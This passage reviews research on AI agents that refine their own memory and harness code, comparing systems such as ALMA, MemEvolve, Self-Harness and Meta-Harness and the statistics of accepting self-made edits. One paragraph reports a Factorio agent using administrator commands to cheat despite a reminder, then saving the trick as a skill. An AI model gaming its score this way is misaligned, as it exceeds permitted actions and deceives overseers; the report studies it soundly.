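Prime Agent beat Pi on eight of the nine tests, and Claude Code and Codex on six each. Most of the gaps with Claude Code and Codex were small, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals. Claude Code and Codex both scored at least 0.90 on OOLONG, which left little room for improvement. Most of the tests also involve a single long input, so they measure how the model handles that input more than whether it benefits from lessons saved in earlier tasks.

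Another test was the nanoGPT speedrun, in which an agent tries to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set standard. With three different models, the choice of harness made little difference to the final records compared with the noise between runs, but it did change how the agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Kimi K3 wrote itself a function for testing ideas and used it for about 90 trial experiments and all 19 of its validated records. A reusable tool like this can make an agent's work more orderly without improving its results.

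The longest test of refinement was in Factorio, a game about building automated factories. In a seven-day run, Claude Sonnet 5 and its subagents wrote 23.4 million tokens and researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies, with no sign of stalling. At one point the agent reset the world by mistake, which cut its technologies from five to one, but it recovered. Karten and colleagues say refinement allowed this steady progress. There was no matching run without refinement, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the saved entries and how much from the 633 subagents that the main session started.

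In another Factorio run, the agent discovered administrator commands that could put resources straight into its machines. It used them despite a timed reminder not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill. The method raised the measured score, and refinement is broadly meant to keep procedures that do so. Versions and rollback help only after someone notices such an entry, so Karten and colleagues also recommend limiting the agent's permissions and independently checking the game state.

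### Searching for a better memory design

In ACE and Prime Agent, engineers decide what kinds of entries exist and how the harness loads them. Another approach is to have a model redesign the memory itself.

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) introduces ALMA, a system in which GPT-5 writes memory designs as Python programs. Each program must have one function that updates the memory after a task and another that retrieves material for a new task. GPT-5 can choose everything else, including the type of database, what to extract from each run and how to search for it.

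To score a design, ALMA first fills the memory by having an agent based on the much smaller GPT-5-nano work through half of a set of learning tasks. The agent then attempts the other half three times with the memory frozen, and its average success rate is the design's score. GPT-5 reads the code and logs of up to five earlier designs and writes new ones. ALMA favours earlier designs that scored well or that it has rarely built on. After 11 steps, it had produced 43 designs for each of four text-based games. Xiong and colleagues then tested the best design for each game on new tasks.

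| Memory | Average success with GPT-5-nano | Average success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Best of four hand-made designs | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ALMA | 12.3% | 53.9% |

On average, the best hand-made design was the simplest, which retrieves the most similar past run. ALMA's designs did better overall, but on the puzzle game Baba Is AI, they tied with simple retrieval when the agent used GPT-5-nano and did worse than Dynamic Cheatsheet when it used GPT-5-mini.

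For games about finding and moving objects, the designs tended to store locations and room layouts. For puzzles, they stored strategies and plans. This suggests that ALMA adapted the memory to each game, but it also makes the comparison with hand-made memory less fair, because ALMA could try dozens of designs on each game and the hand-made designs didn't come from a comparable search. A fairer test would give engineers the same learning tasks and the same number of attempts.

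The search strategy mattered too. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a version of ALMA that always built on the best design so far reached 77.1% with GPT-5-mini, below the 80.0% for simple retrieval. ALMA's broader search reached 87.1%. Each strategy's result comes from a single search, so luck may account for part of the gap.

ALMA fails the authorship test, because a stronger model designed the memory for a weaker one. Its designs also stay fixed after the search, so the agent can keep adding memories but can't change how the memory works.

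*MemEvolve* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5-mini both to do the tasks and to redesign the agent's memory. It splits memory into four modules that encode experience, store it, retrieve it and manage it, for example by merging or deleting old entries. The agent tries each design on 60 tasks, starting with an empty memory. MemEvolve ranks the designs by success, cost and delay, keeps the best one, and has the model diagnose that design's faults and write three variants. The main experiments ran three rounds.

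The researchers evolved a memory on one set of research tasks, then used three other benchmarks to compare it with no memory and with seven hand-made designs.

| Memory | GAIA | xBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Best hand-made design on each benchmark | 69.7% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| MemEvolve | 73.3% | 74.0% | 74.7% |

Extra model use during the tests probably doesn't explain the gains, since the cost per task was close to that of the agent without memory. But the margins over the best hand-made designs are small, at three questions out of 100 on xBench and two out of 170 on WebWalkerQA.

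MemEvolve also starts from a hand-made memory. In the paper's detailed example, this was AgentKB, which originally couldn't add new experience. Later versions could save tools as well as advice and periodically tidy the store. AgentKB is not one of the seven designs in the comparison, so these results don't measure how much the redesign improved on it.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

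*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. For 13 of them, it tested whether experience from earlier tasks helped with later ones in tool use, web search and simulated household work. It also tested how well memory made up for a small context window on tasks with many turns. When the history exceeded the token budget, the harness kept the memory and dropped the oldest turns.

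The table shows the average rank on the first set of tests and success rates on the second. The ranking covers 16 systems, including three models without memory, and a lower rank is better.

| Memory | Average rank on later tasks | Success with 16,000 tokens | Success with 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 28.5% | 39.5% |
| SkillWeaver (a skill library) | 12.2 | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| MemEvolve | 8.8 | 36.0% | 43.0% |
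| ACE | 8.2 | 32.0% | 41.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 6.9 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| AgentKB | 6.5 | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ReasoningBank (lessons from similar tasks) | 5.4 | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| A-MEM (general long-term memory) | 5.2 | 37.5% | 40.0% |

MemEvolve and ACE both ranked above the model without memory on later tasks, but below keyword search, a far simpler method. AgentKB also ranked above MemEvolve. On xBench, MemEvolve scored 73.0%, compared with 74.0% without memory. These results suggest that a memory design produced by automatic search isn't reliably better than a good hand-made one, though they don't refute the original results, which used a different underlying model and agent. The evidence that agents can write useful lessons is firmer than the evidence that they can invent better ways to store them.

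SkillWeaver did slightly worse on later tasks than using no memory, even though saved skills seemed valuable in Continual Harness. The games in ARC-AGI-3 reuse their rules from level to level, so a program that works once will often work again. Wang and colleagues similarly found that memory helped most when stored experience matched the decisions in the new task, and could do harm when the two didn't match.

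They also report that ACE raised the model's score from zero without memory to 13.0% on the hardest third of the tasks that required new knowledge. But they had classed tasks as hardest because the model scored low on them without memory, which guaranteed a low baseline. On the easiest third, chosen for the model's high scores without memory, ACE lowered the result from 52.1% to 44.8%.

In tests with different token budgets, ReasoningBank scored 43.0% with 16,000 tokens, while the model without memory scored 39.5% with 128,000. The model without memory scored 45.3% with 64,000 tokens, so a larger budget didn't always help and the exact comparison is uncertain. ReasoningBank improved to 48.0% with a larger budget, which suggests that its notes made up for much of the missing history but not all of it. People had designed how it stored and retrieved those notes.

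## Agents that rewrite the code of their harness

Saved lessons and skills add to what an agent can read, while the harness's code controls when to summarise the history, how much of a tool's output to keep and when to start a subagent. Several systems let agents edit that code, with higher scores reported for most of them. Higher scores aren't enough to support the third premise, which is about how agents use external state. For example, an agent can improve by learning to run the tests before it stops, without getting any better at handling a long history.

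### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine had to prove that a change was useful before making it. *HELIX* (2026) describes the DGM as replacing this proof with "empirical variation, benchmark selection, and an archive" of earlier versions.

The search starts with one simple agent that has a command line and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks a version from the archive, favouring those that score well and those with few descendants. That version receives its own source code and a diagnosis of a task it failed, then writes a changed copy of itself. The system tests the copy on coding tasks in an isolated environment. A copy that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because later improvements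 may build on a change that doesn't help at first.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the agents' score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with the same underlying model. The agents improved less when the researchers dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, or when the original agent made all the edits.

Some of the changes concerned long context. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file. Later versions could view a range of lines and replace a single passage, which keeps the rest of a long file out of the history. The researchers also list better management of a long context window among the improvements. Other changes, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, were unrelated to context length. The rise of 30 percentage points is for all the changes combined.

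*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of this design. Rewriting a program is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself, but an agent that reviews essays would not get this benefit from practice. A hyperagent therefore puts a task agent and a "meta agent" in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including its own part. In the experiments, the meta agents gained a persistent memory and a way to track how earlier versions had performed, and these additions also helped in other fields. They change the update procedure, so they don't directly affect how a long task fits into the context window.

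### How Self-Harness works

A DGM agent can change any part of its program. *Self-Harness* describes a more cautious method. The agent makes small edits to one configuration file, and a test compares each edited harness with the current one. The same model does the tasks and proposes the changes.

The starting harness is deliberately minimal, with a short system prompt and basic tools for reading and editing files and running commands. The editable file contains functions that return the agent's instructions, skills, subagents and memory files, along with a limit on tool use that is switched off at first. Each round has three stages.

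In the first stage, the system looks for patterns in the agent's failures. The agent attempts a set of held-in tasks, and the benchmark's checker determines which attempts passed. The system gives each failure a signature with three parts: what the checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism involved. It groups failures only when all three parts match. For example, two runs might both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it started a huge download. The system would put them in different groups, since they need different fixes.

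In the second stage, the model proposes several distinct edits based on the main failure patterns, the parts of the harness it may change, examples of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of earlier attempts. Each edit must address one failure mechanism and leave everything else alone. The model also records each edit's expected effect and what the edit might break.

The third stage is the regression test. The system runs each edited harness on the held-in tasks and on held-out tasks whose records the proposer never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only if

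Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

The system rejects an edit that gains six passes on the held-in tasks but loses one on the held-out tasks, even though the total goes up by five. If it accepts several compatible edits, it merges them, and the next round starts from the merged harness.

### What Self-Harness gained

The researchers ran this procedure with three open models on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified is a checked subset of SWE-bench, and AppWorld is a set of simulated apps that ACE also used. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed with the starting harness and with the final one.

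| Benchmark | Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
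| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All 18 scores rose, which is less surprising given that the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. The held-out tasks also helped select the edits, so they are not a fully independent test. The sizes of the gains are more informative, and they vary widely. GLM-5's held-out gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one more pass in 66 attempts, while its held-out score on AppWorld nearly doubled.

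The model, tools and budget stayed the same throughout, which makes this some of the best evidence that a model can improve its own harness. But the starting harness was bare and untuned, so some of the gain may come from rediscovering rules that any experienced engineer would have included. GLM-5's large improvement on AppWorld came with two new rules. The first required the agent to read every page of results before changing any records, similar to a lesson ACE had learned about the same benchmark. The second required it to distinguish requests for action from requests for information.

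Of the seven edits to the harness's Python file that MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 kept on Terminal-Bench, five reworded the instructions stored in it. These told the agent, for instance, to create the required output file early or never to retry exactly the same failed command. The other two edits added control code that sends the model a message, one after a tool error and the other after 50 tool messages. The second message tells the model to stop repeating itself, summarise its evidence and take the smallest remaining step, but it doesn't remove anything from the history.

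On the other benchmarks, MiniMax M2.5 created a subagent that checks whether a patch contains any changes, one that runs the relevant test and one that audits the state of the apps. Qwen3.5 created a patch verifier. These subagents have their own context windows, but they catch mistakes rather than read material that doesn't fit in the main session.

### Outside proposers with more freedom

*Meta-Harness* (Yoonho Lee, Roshen Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an outside coding agent, the proposer, can rewrite the entire harness, including the code that compacts the history. The system saves every candidate's code, scores and full run records in a folder, and the proposer can open any of them before writing the next candidate. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in controlled comparisons, the search stalled near the baseline when the proposer had only scores or short summaries,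 and did much better when it had the raw records. The proposer therefore has to handle long inputs too, which it does by context offloading.

Two of Meta-Harness's results depend on what the harness puts in the context window. In a text-classification test where the agent learns from a stream of examples, the harness it discovered beat ACE by 7.7 percentage points while using about a quarter as many context tokens. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a method it discovered for retrieving worked examples raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. On Terminal-Bench, a useful edit made the harness collect facts about the computer, such as which programming languages were installed, before the agent's first step.

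*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes AHE, which also edits a coding agent's harness without changing its model. It raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0. A separate "evolve agent" proposes the edits. *Self-Harness* groups AHE with Meta-Harness as a method in which a stronger outside agent improves a weaker one. Greyling writes in *Auto Agentic Harness Engineering* that each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break. In the next round, AHE compares the prediction with the results, keeps the edits that worked and restores the old version of any file whose edit did harm.

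AHE can change tools, prompts, memory and middleware, the code that runs between the model and its tools. Greyling identifies three changes as durable: tools that show hints about what the task requires, a final check resembling the benchmark's own, and a memory of 12 specific boundary cases. A 79-line prompt telling the agent to be careful was not durable. None of the three changes frees space in the context window, so AHE's gain of 7.3 points is little evidence of how well it would handle long histories.

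Zhu and Chen (2026) later used the Meta-Harness method in *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis*, and they report a score after each edit, which makes the effect of each edit clearer. They started with a simple agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that had to answer 50 questions using databases, spreadsheets and documents. The score measures how much of the correct table the agent recovers, with a small penalty for extra columns. A separate coding agent read the logs, proposed an edit and reran the tasks, and the system kept any version that scored at least as well as the best so far.

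| Step | Edit | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Simple tool-using loop | 0.359 |
| 1 | Add a planning subagent | 0.527 |
| 2 | Fix errors in planning and data inspection | 0.566 |
| 3 | Add automatic compaction | 0.606 |
| 4 | Standardise error messages and tool results | 0.608 |
| 5 | Remove task-specific text from the prompt | 0.626 |
| 6 | Add a verifier and an answer formatter | 0.640 |
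| 7 | Select only the relevant background material | 0.676 |
| 8 | Replace raw data reading with data profiles | 0.683 |
| 9 | Add tools for writing and editing files | 0.717 |

A tenth edit, a document parser, raised the score to 0.765, but the researchers added it by hand.

As the context window fills, the compaction code first drops old failed tool calls, then shortens old tool results, and only then has the model summarise early turns. Zhu and Chen note that this resembles the method in Claude Code, so the search reproduced a known design. The code was still useful, since the increase of 0.040 is equivalent to two more fully correct answers out of 50.

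Selecting background material and replacing raw data with profiles also saved space. Together with compaction, these two edits account for 0.083 of the total rise of 0.358, just under a quarter. The planning subagent contributed 0.168, but Zhu and Chen attribute this to looking at the data before acting. The breakdown is rough, because each edit's effect depends on the edits before it and a difference of two questions could be due to chance. The scores also appear to come from the same 50 tasks that guided the search.

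### Controlling what agents tell each other

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, claim that better context management is the main reason their method works. The harness they edit is a long prompt, not a program, but it describes a complete control loop. It lists agents with their roles and instructions, and "hops" set out the order of the steps. A "contract" states what each agent must report to the orchestrator, which directs the work. For example, a contract might require a data-preparation agent to return the location of the cleaned file, the number of rows removed and any doubtful columns, but not its full history.

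The procedure needs only one new run per revision. The agent does the task, and a judge model compares the result with the one from the previous version of the harness. Another model call then takes the current harness and the history of these verdicts, but not the judge's criteria, and writes the next version. The process stops when too few tasks improve from one version to the next.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which they had a model write from job advertisements. After two revisions of the harness, Claude Opus 4.8 at its "high" reasoning setting beat the same model at all three more expensive settings. The run with the revised harness cost 60% less than one of these, "ultracode", in which Claude Code can start subagents through a workflow that Anthropic designed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also after two revisions, won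 20 of 30 comparisons against the maximum setting at 7% lower cost.

Token counts are the main evidence for the explanation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 wrote roughly the same amount of text across revisions while the results improved, so longer reasoning probably wasn't the cause. Cache traffic, which partly reflects how much earlier text the agents carry from call to call, was 64% lower than with ultracode. Lee and colleagues also compared the wording of successive harnesses and found that contracts became the most clearly tailored to each task.

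This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. The model revised the harness under instructions to concentrate on contracts and hops, so systematic changes to the contracts are unsurprising. Lee and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational. They didn't put the original contracts back into a final harness to see whether performance fell. The revised harness used much less cache traffic than ultracode, but 69% more than plain Opus 4.8 at the same reasoning setting.

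The savings also seem to leave out the cost of finding the harness. The final run cost 1.69 times as much as a plain run at the high setting, and ultracode cost 4.15 times as much. Reaching the second revision takes three runs of the task. If all three cost about the same, the total is about 5.1 times the cost of a plain run, not counting the judge. The method would therefore save money only if the user repeated the same task, or a very similar one, several times. Lee and colleagues themselves cite evidence that, once search costs are included, automatic harness search does not consistently beat sampling more answers or refining them.

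### Tools that replace a series of calls

An agent can also save context space by writing a tool that does many small steps in one call and returns only the values the model needs.

Codex did this in the spreadsheet demonstration that Wei and colleagues describe. Its tools replaced most of the separate calls but saved tokens only from the second task on. Judging by the running totals, the saving per task then grew from about 24,800 tokens on the second task to 32,800 on the fifth.

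Wei and colleagues give two figures for the extra tokens on the first task, 6,453 and 4,895, and do not resolve the discrepancy. They say that showing the tools caused the savings would need repeated runs with equal budgets and equally good answers. The spreadsheets also involved similar calculations, which is when a saved tool helps most.

The HarnessOpt system improved how a harness previews spreadsheets, checks its output and recovers from failed tool calls. On a spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 29.89% to 76.51%. The previews affect what enters the context window, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from them rather than from the checks and recovery code.

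### Which edits changed the use of the window

The next table sorts the edits by whether they changed compaction, retrieval, the shortening of tool output or delegation to subagents.

| System | Who proposed the edits | Edits of these four kinds | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent itself | Viewing part of a file; managing a long history | Replacing single passages; choosing among attempts |
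| Self-Harness | The same model | Subagents, but only for checking work | Early output files, retry rules, loop limits, tests, reading all pages |
| Meta-Harness | An outside coding agent | Choosing and retrieving examples | Facts about the computer |
| Zhu and Chen's data agent | An outside coding agent | Compaction, selected background, data profiles, a planning subagent | Error formats, answer checks, file tools |
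| AHE (durable edits) | A separate agent | None | Task hints, a final check, notes on boundary cases |
| Recursive Harness Self-Improvement | A separate model call | Contracts limiting what subagents report | Acceptance checks, fallback rules |
| Codex spreadsheet tools | The agent itself | Batch lookup and summaries | None described |

Outside proposers produced most of the context edits whose effects have been measured. In Self-Harness, the most carefully controlled of the same-model experiments, the agents mainly added checks, retry rules and reminders.

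The models may still have been capable of improving compaction, but the file they could edit had no function for it. The tasks may not have needed it either, since an AppWorld run lasts at most 50 turns and its history may fit in the window. Context faults are also harder to find than a fault like a missing file, which the checker reports directly. If a summary drops a constraint on turn 30, the checker may report only a failed test, and someone has to trace the error back through the record.

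The acceptance test also affects whether a system keeps edits that only save context. Self-Harness accepts an edit only if the agent then solves at least one more task, so it would reject an edit that only halved the length of the history. SoL-Pi keeps edits that improve the trade-off between tasks solved and tokens used. Shah and Kathrotia report that penalising wasted tokens in this way reduced the text passing through the context without lowering the success rate. SoL-Pi uses an outside proposer, but an agent that edits itself could use the same rule.

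The third premise is therefore well supported in its general form, because models can improve their own harnesses through tested changes. The support is much weaker for changes to how harnesses handle external state. The DGM and Codex both made such changes, but neither experiment compared the original and edited harnesses on inputs longer than the context window.

### Compaction policies written by the agent

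Wang and Akella's harness, ext, released in December 2026, comes closer to that comparison. It lets the agent write policies for its own execution, including when to compact the history. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) point out that products such as Claude Code and Codex compact at preset thresholds and with generic instructions, although the agent has more information about its current task than the engineers who chose those settings.

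The name in the title refers to eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the operating system's core, but only after a verifier has checked that they are safe to run there. In ext, a verifier has to prove that each policy obeys specified rules before the harness loads it. For example, a rule might forbid policies from deleting the user's original request. This requirement is far weaker than Schmidhuber's. The verifier has to prove that a policy obeys the rules, not that it helps, so a policy could pass and still compact the context at a bad time.

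Wang and Akella compared ext with ordinary Claude Code on a large programming task, building a server like the one behind the social network Mastodon. Both used Claude Opus 5.5 with a context budget of 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of the largest windows now available. Wang and Akella conclude that the timing of compaction decides whether the build finishes.

Timing could matter so much partly because Claude Code ends a session if the context refills right after compaction three times in a row. Suppose the instructions and the new summary take up 60,000 tokens, and the agent immediately needs three files of 15,000 tokens each. That brings the total to 105,000, so the harness has to compact again before the agent can do any work. An agent with advance warning could compact after finishing one part of the server, when it no longer needed the details, and then open the next files one at a time.

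The comparison had only one run per setup, so it can't separate the effect of the policy from chance. Two runs of the same agent can differ considerably on a project of this size, because an early decision about how to divide the code affects the length of every file the agent later has to read. But the task exceeded the budget, the agent wrote the policy, and professional engineers had tuned the alternative harness. Repeated runs of this experiment would therefore test the third premise more directly than further gains on short coding tasks.

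## How much testing it takes to accept a change

The fourth premise is that the changes an agent keeps are real and general gains. One run of each harness, as in Wang and Akella's comparison, isn't enough to establish this. Testing on more tasks helps, but an agent usually tries several edits on the same tasks and keeps the one with the best score, which tends to be too high.

### Why the best score is too high

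Suppose an agent tries four edits that have no effect, and random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the four will appear to gain about 5 points, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The best of 16 would appear to gain about 9.

Harmful edits can also pass. An edit that lowers true performance by 5 points, measured with the same random error, will still outscore the current harness about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, so the agent records an improvement even though its performance has fallen.

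In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for short tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions. A "greedy" rule kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang used another 600 tasks, not used for selection, to check whether the gains were real.

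After the first round, 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. With 16 tasks for selecting rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on separate tasks. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Stricter rules, such as choosing an edit on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half, did no better than the greedy rule over whole runs, so an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. One possible reason is that the current version's score is also partly luck, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. This would make the greedy rule stricter than it looks, but it could also block real improvements. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", though they did not isolate its effect.

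A second measurement gives a less biased score. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that reran its best prompt on the validation tasks and got a score 4.2 points lower. The agent then decided to treat only consistent gains of 3 to 5 points as real. Rerunning the same tasks corrects for lucky runs, but not for an edit that happens to suit those tasks.

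### A bound for fresh tasks

Wei and colleagues give a rule that limits the chance of accepting any harmful edit during a whole run. It measures loss, which is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so a negative change is an improvement. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Run the current and edited harnesses on the same m tasks and subtract the current harness's loss from the edited one's. Each difference lies between −1 (a failure fixed) and 1 (a success broken).
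2. Take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the true change exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−mε²/2).
3. With K candidates in each of T rounds, there are KT comparisons. The chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most KT × e^(−mε²/2).
4. Set this equal to the acceptable error probability, δ, and solve for ε.

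With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison then satisfies

true change in loss ≤ measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

The agent accepts an edit only if the right-hand side is below zero, which happens when the measured improvement is larger than the square-root term, called the margin.

With four candidates in each of ten rounds and δ = 0.05, the margin for 89 tasks is about 0.39, so an edited harness would have to solve at least 35 more tasks than the current one to be accepted. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 5,350 tasks. Each round needs fresh tasks, so the full run would need about 53,500. The number of candidates matters much less. Trying 40 per round instead of four would raise the 89-task margin only to 0.45.

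Few systems use fresh tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that Self-Harness and HarnessBank both reuse tasks during the search. *HarnessPro* (2026) describes a system that selects harnesses with the same generated tests in every round and saves a separate test set until the end. The final test gives a fair estimate of the finished harness's performance, but it can't stop the system from accepting a bad edit earlier. Hiding the reused tasks from the proposer doesn't solve the problem either, because each decision based on them affects which edits come next.

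### Cheaper tests

The bound is conservative because it allows for the largest possible variation between tasks. If the two harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks, which is near the top of the range in Hu and Tang's experiments, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.14 for 89 tasks. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 730 tasks per round instead of 5,350. Even with that many tasks, an edit with a true gain of exactly 0.05 would pass only about half the time.

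A sequential test can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes one that works like a betting game. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. On every other task, it bets half its wealth on the edited version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The test accepts the edit if the wealth reaches 20. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of reaching that threshold. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

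ZayxShawn tried this on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 reused tasks. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on separate tasks. PACE accepted only the one real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE, so most of the benefit came from requiring stronger evidence.

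PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision, so 40 useless edits could still lead to two false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing tasks, invalidates the guarantee. Their preregistered runs didn't reproduce the decline that ZayxShawn saw under the greedy rule. PACE can also miss smaller gains. When the planted instruction was less harmful, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18.

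### Fixing failures without breaking successes

Agents often propose edits in response to failures, and an edit that fixes those failures may break tasks that already work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* treats the two effects separately. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate and L the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall expected score. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that already succeed. Then

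overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and an edit fixes a third of those failures, so L = 0.10. If D is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065. If D is 0.15, the possible loss is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, which is more than L, so the formula guarantees no gain.

An agent can only estimate these quantities, so the paper proposes a "Two-Gate" rule. The estimate of L must be at least a threshold τ, and the estimate of D must be at most an allowed change d. The guaranteed gain, after subtracting measurement error, must also be positive:

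g = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(d + ε_D) > 0

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the error bound for one estimate. With τ = 0.10, d = 0.05, Ẑ = 0.30, ε_L = ε_D = 0.02 and ε_Z = 0.01, the guaranteed gain is about 0.03.

Guaranteed gains add up across accepted edits. Five edits with g = 0.03 each raise the expected score by at least 0.15, provided none of the error bounds fails. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities. The steps don't have to be independent, but the agent needs new reference data after each accepted edit, and the mix of user tasks must stay the same. If the mix changes, the guaranteed gain shrinks by the total amount of change.

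### The performance ceiling

The Two-Gate rule can't approve further edits once the agent's expected score reaches

1 − (1 − Z)d − ε

where ε now combines the errors in estimating scores, changes on successful tasks and the failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.1, an allowed change of 0.05 and a total error of 0.05, the ceiling is 1 − 0.045 − 0.05 = 0.905. An agent at that level can gain at most another 0.095, and the rule sets aside all of that for possible losses and measurement error. It would reject even an edit that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing.

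The paper's alternative, the "Measured-margin" rule, subtracts the losses measured for each edit instead of the largest change allowed. If an edit breaks nothing, the rule subtracts only the 0.05 for error and not the 0.045, so in this example it could approve improvements up to a score of nearly 0.95.

Reaching a higher score requires more precise measurement, and so more runs. Each time the gap to a perfect score halves, any rule that reliably avoids bad edits needs at least twice as many runs in the worst case. The paper's method for the Measured-margin rule then needs about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task.

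Even a total error of 0.05 is hard to achieve under these bounds. One of the paper's numerical illustrations assumes 3,000 tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent on every task, or 120 million runs, and the paper's formulas still give a total error of about 0.10. Sharper bounds would reduce these numbers, but for now the guarantees seem more useful for understanding the problem than for running an agent.

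### Telling bad proposals from weak tests

An agent may stop improving because it no longer produces good edits, or because its tests are too small to confirm that an edit is good. The paper defines "reachability" as the chance that one attempt produces an edit that meets the targets for L and D. If reachability is 10%, four independent attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one such edit, and 22 attempts have a 90% chance.

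The paper's experiment used GPT-5.4 mini and DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods produced 288 candidate edits. The researchers compared the recorded decisions, which were based on 48 validation tasks, with the results of three fresh runs on each of 56 other tasks. On the fresh runs, 95 edits met the target of L ≥ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.50, but the validation test had approved only two.

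One of the rejected edits raised the number of successes from 56 to 89 out of 168 fresh runs. Its estimated L on the validation tasks was 0.146, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038, below the required 0.05, because there were too few tasks to confirm a large improvement.

The other 94 are less certain. Some may have met the target by luck, and a D of up to 0.50 is too loose to guarantee an overall gain. The experiment tested only single edits, so it doesn't show whether gains accumulate in practice as the theory predicts.

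### Limits that more testing can't remove

A larger test can't help if the agent never produces the right edit. In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) divide a harness's shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises when a type of harness can't produce the right behaviour, generalization error when feedback is limited, and optimization error when the update procedure misses the best harness that the feedback supports. They added user preferences to AppWorld and measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5 violated them.

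Written instructions worked well for simple preferences. An instruction to end text messages with the user's first name cut violations from 100% to zero. When the agent had to keep a running total of payments, it still made mistakes 44% of the time with a written instruction, but made none when the harness calculated the total in code. An agent that can edit only its notes would never find that fix, however well it tested those notes.

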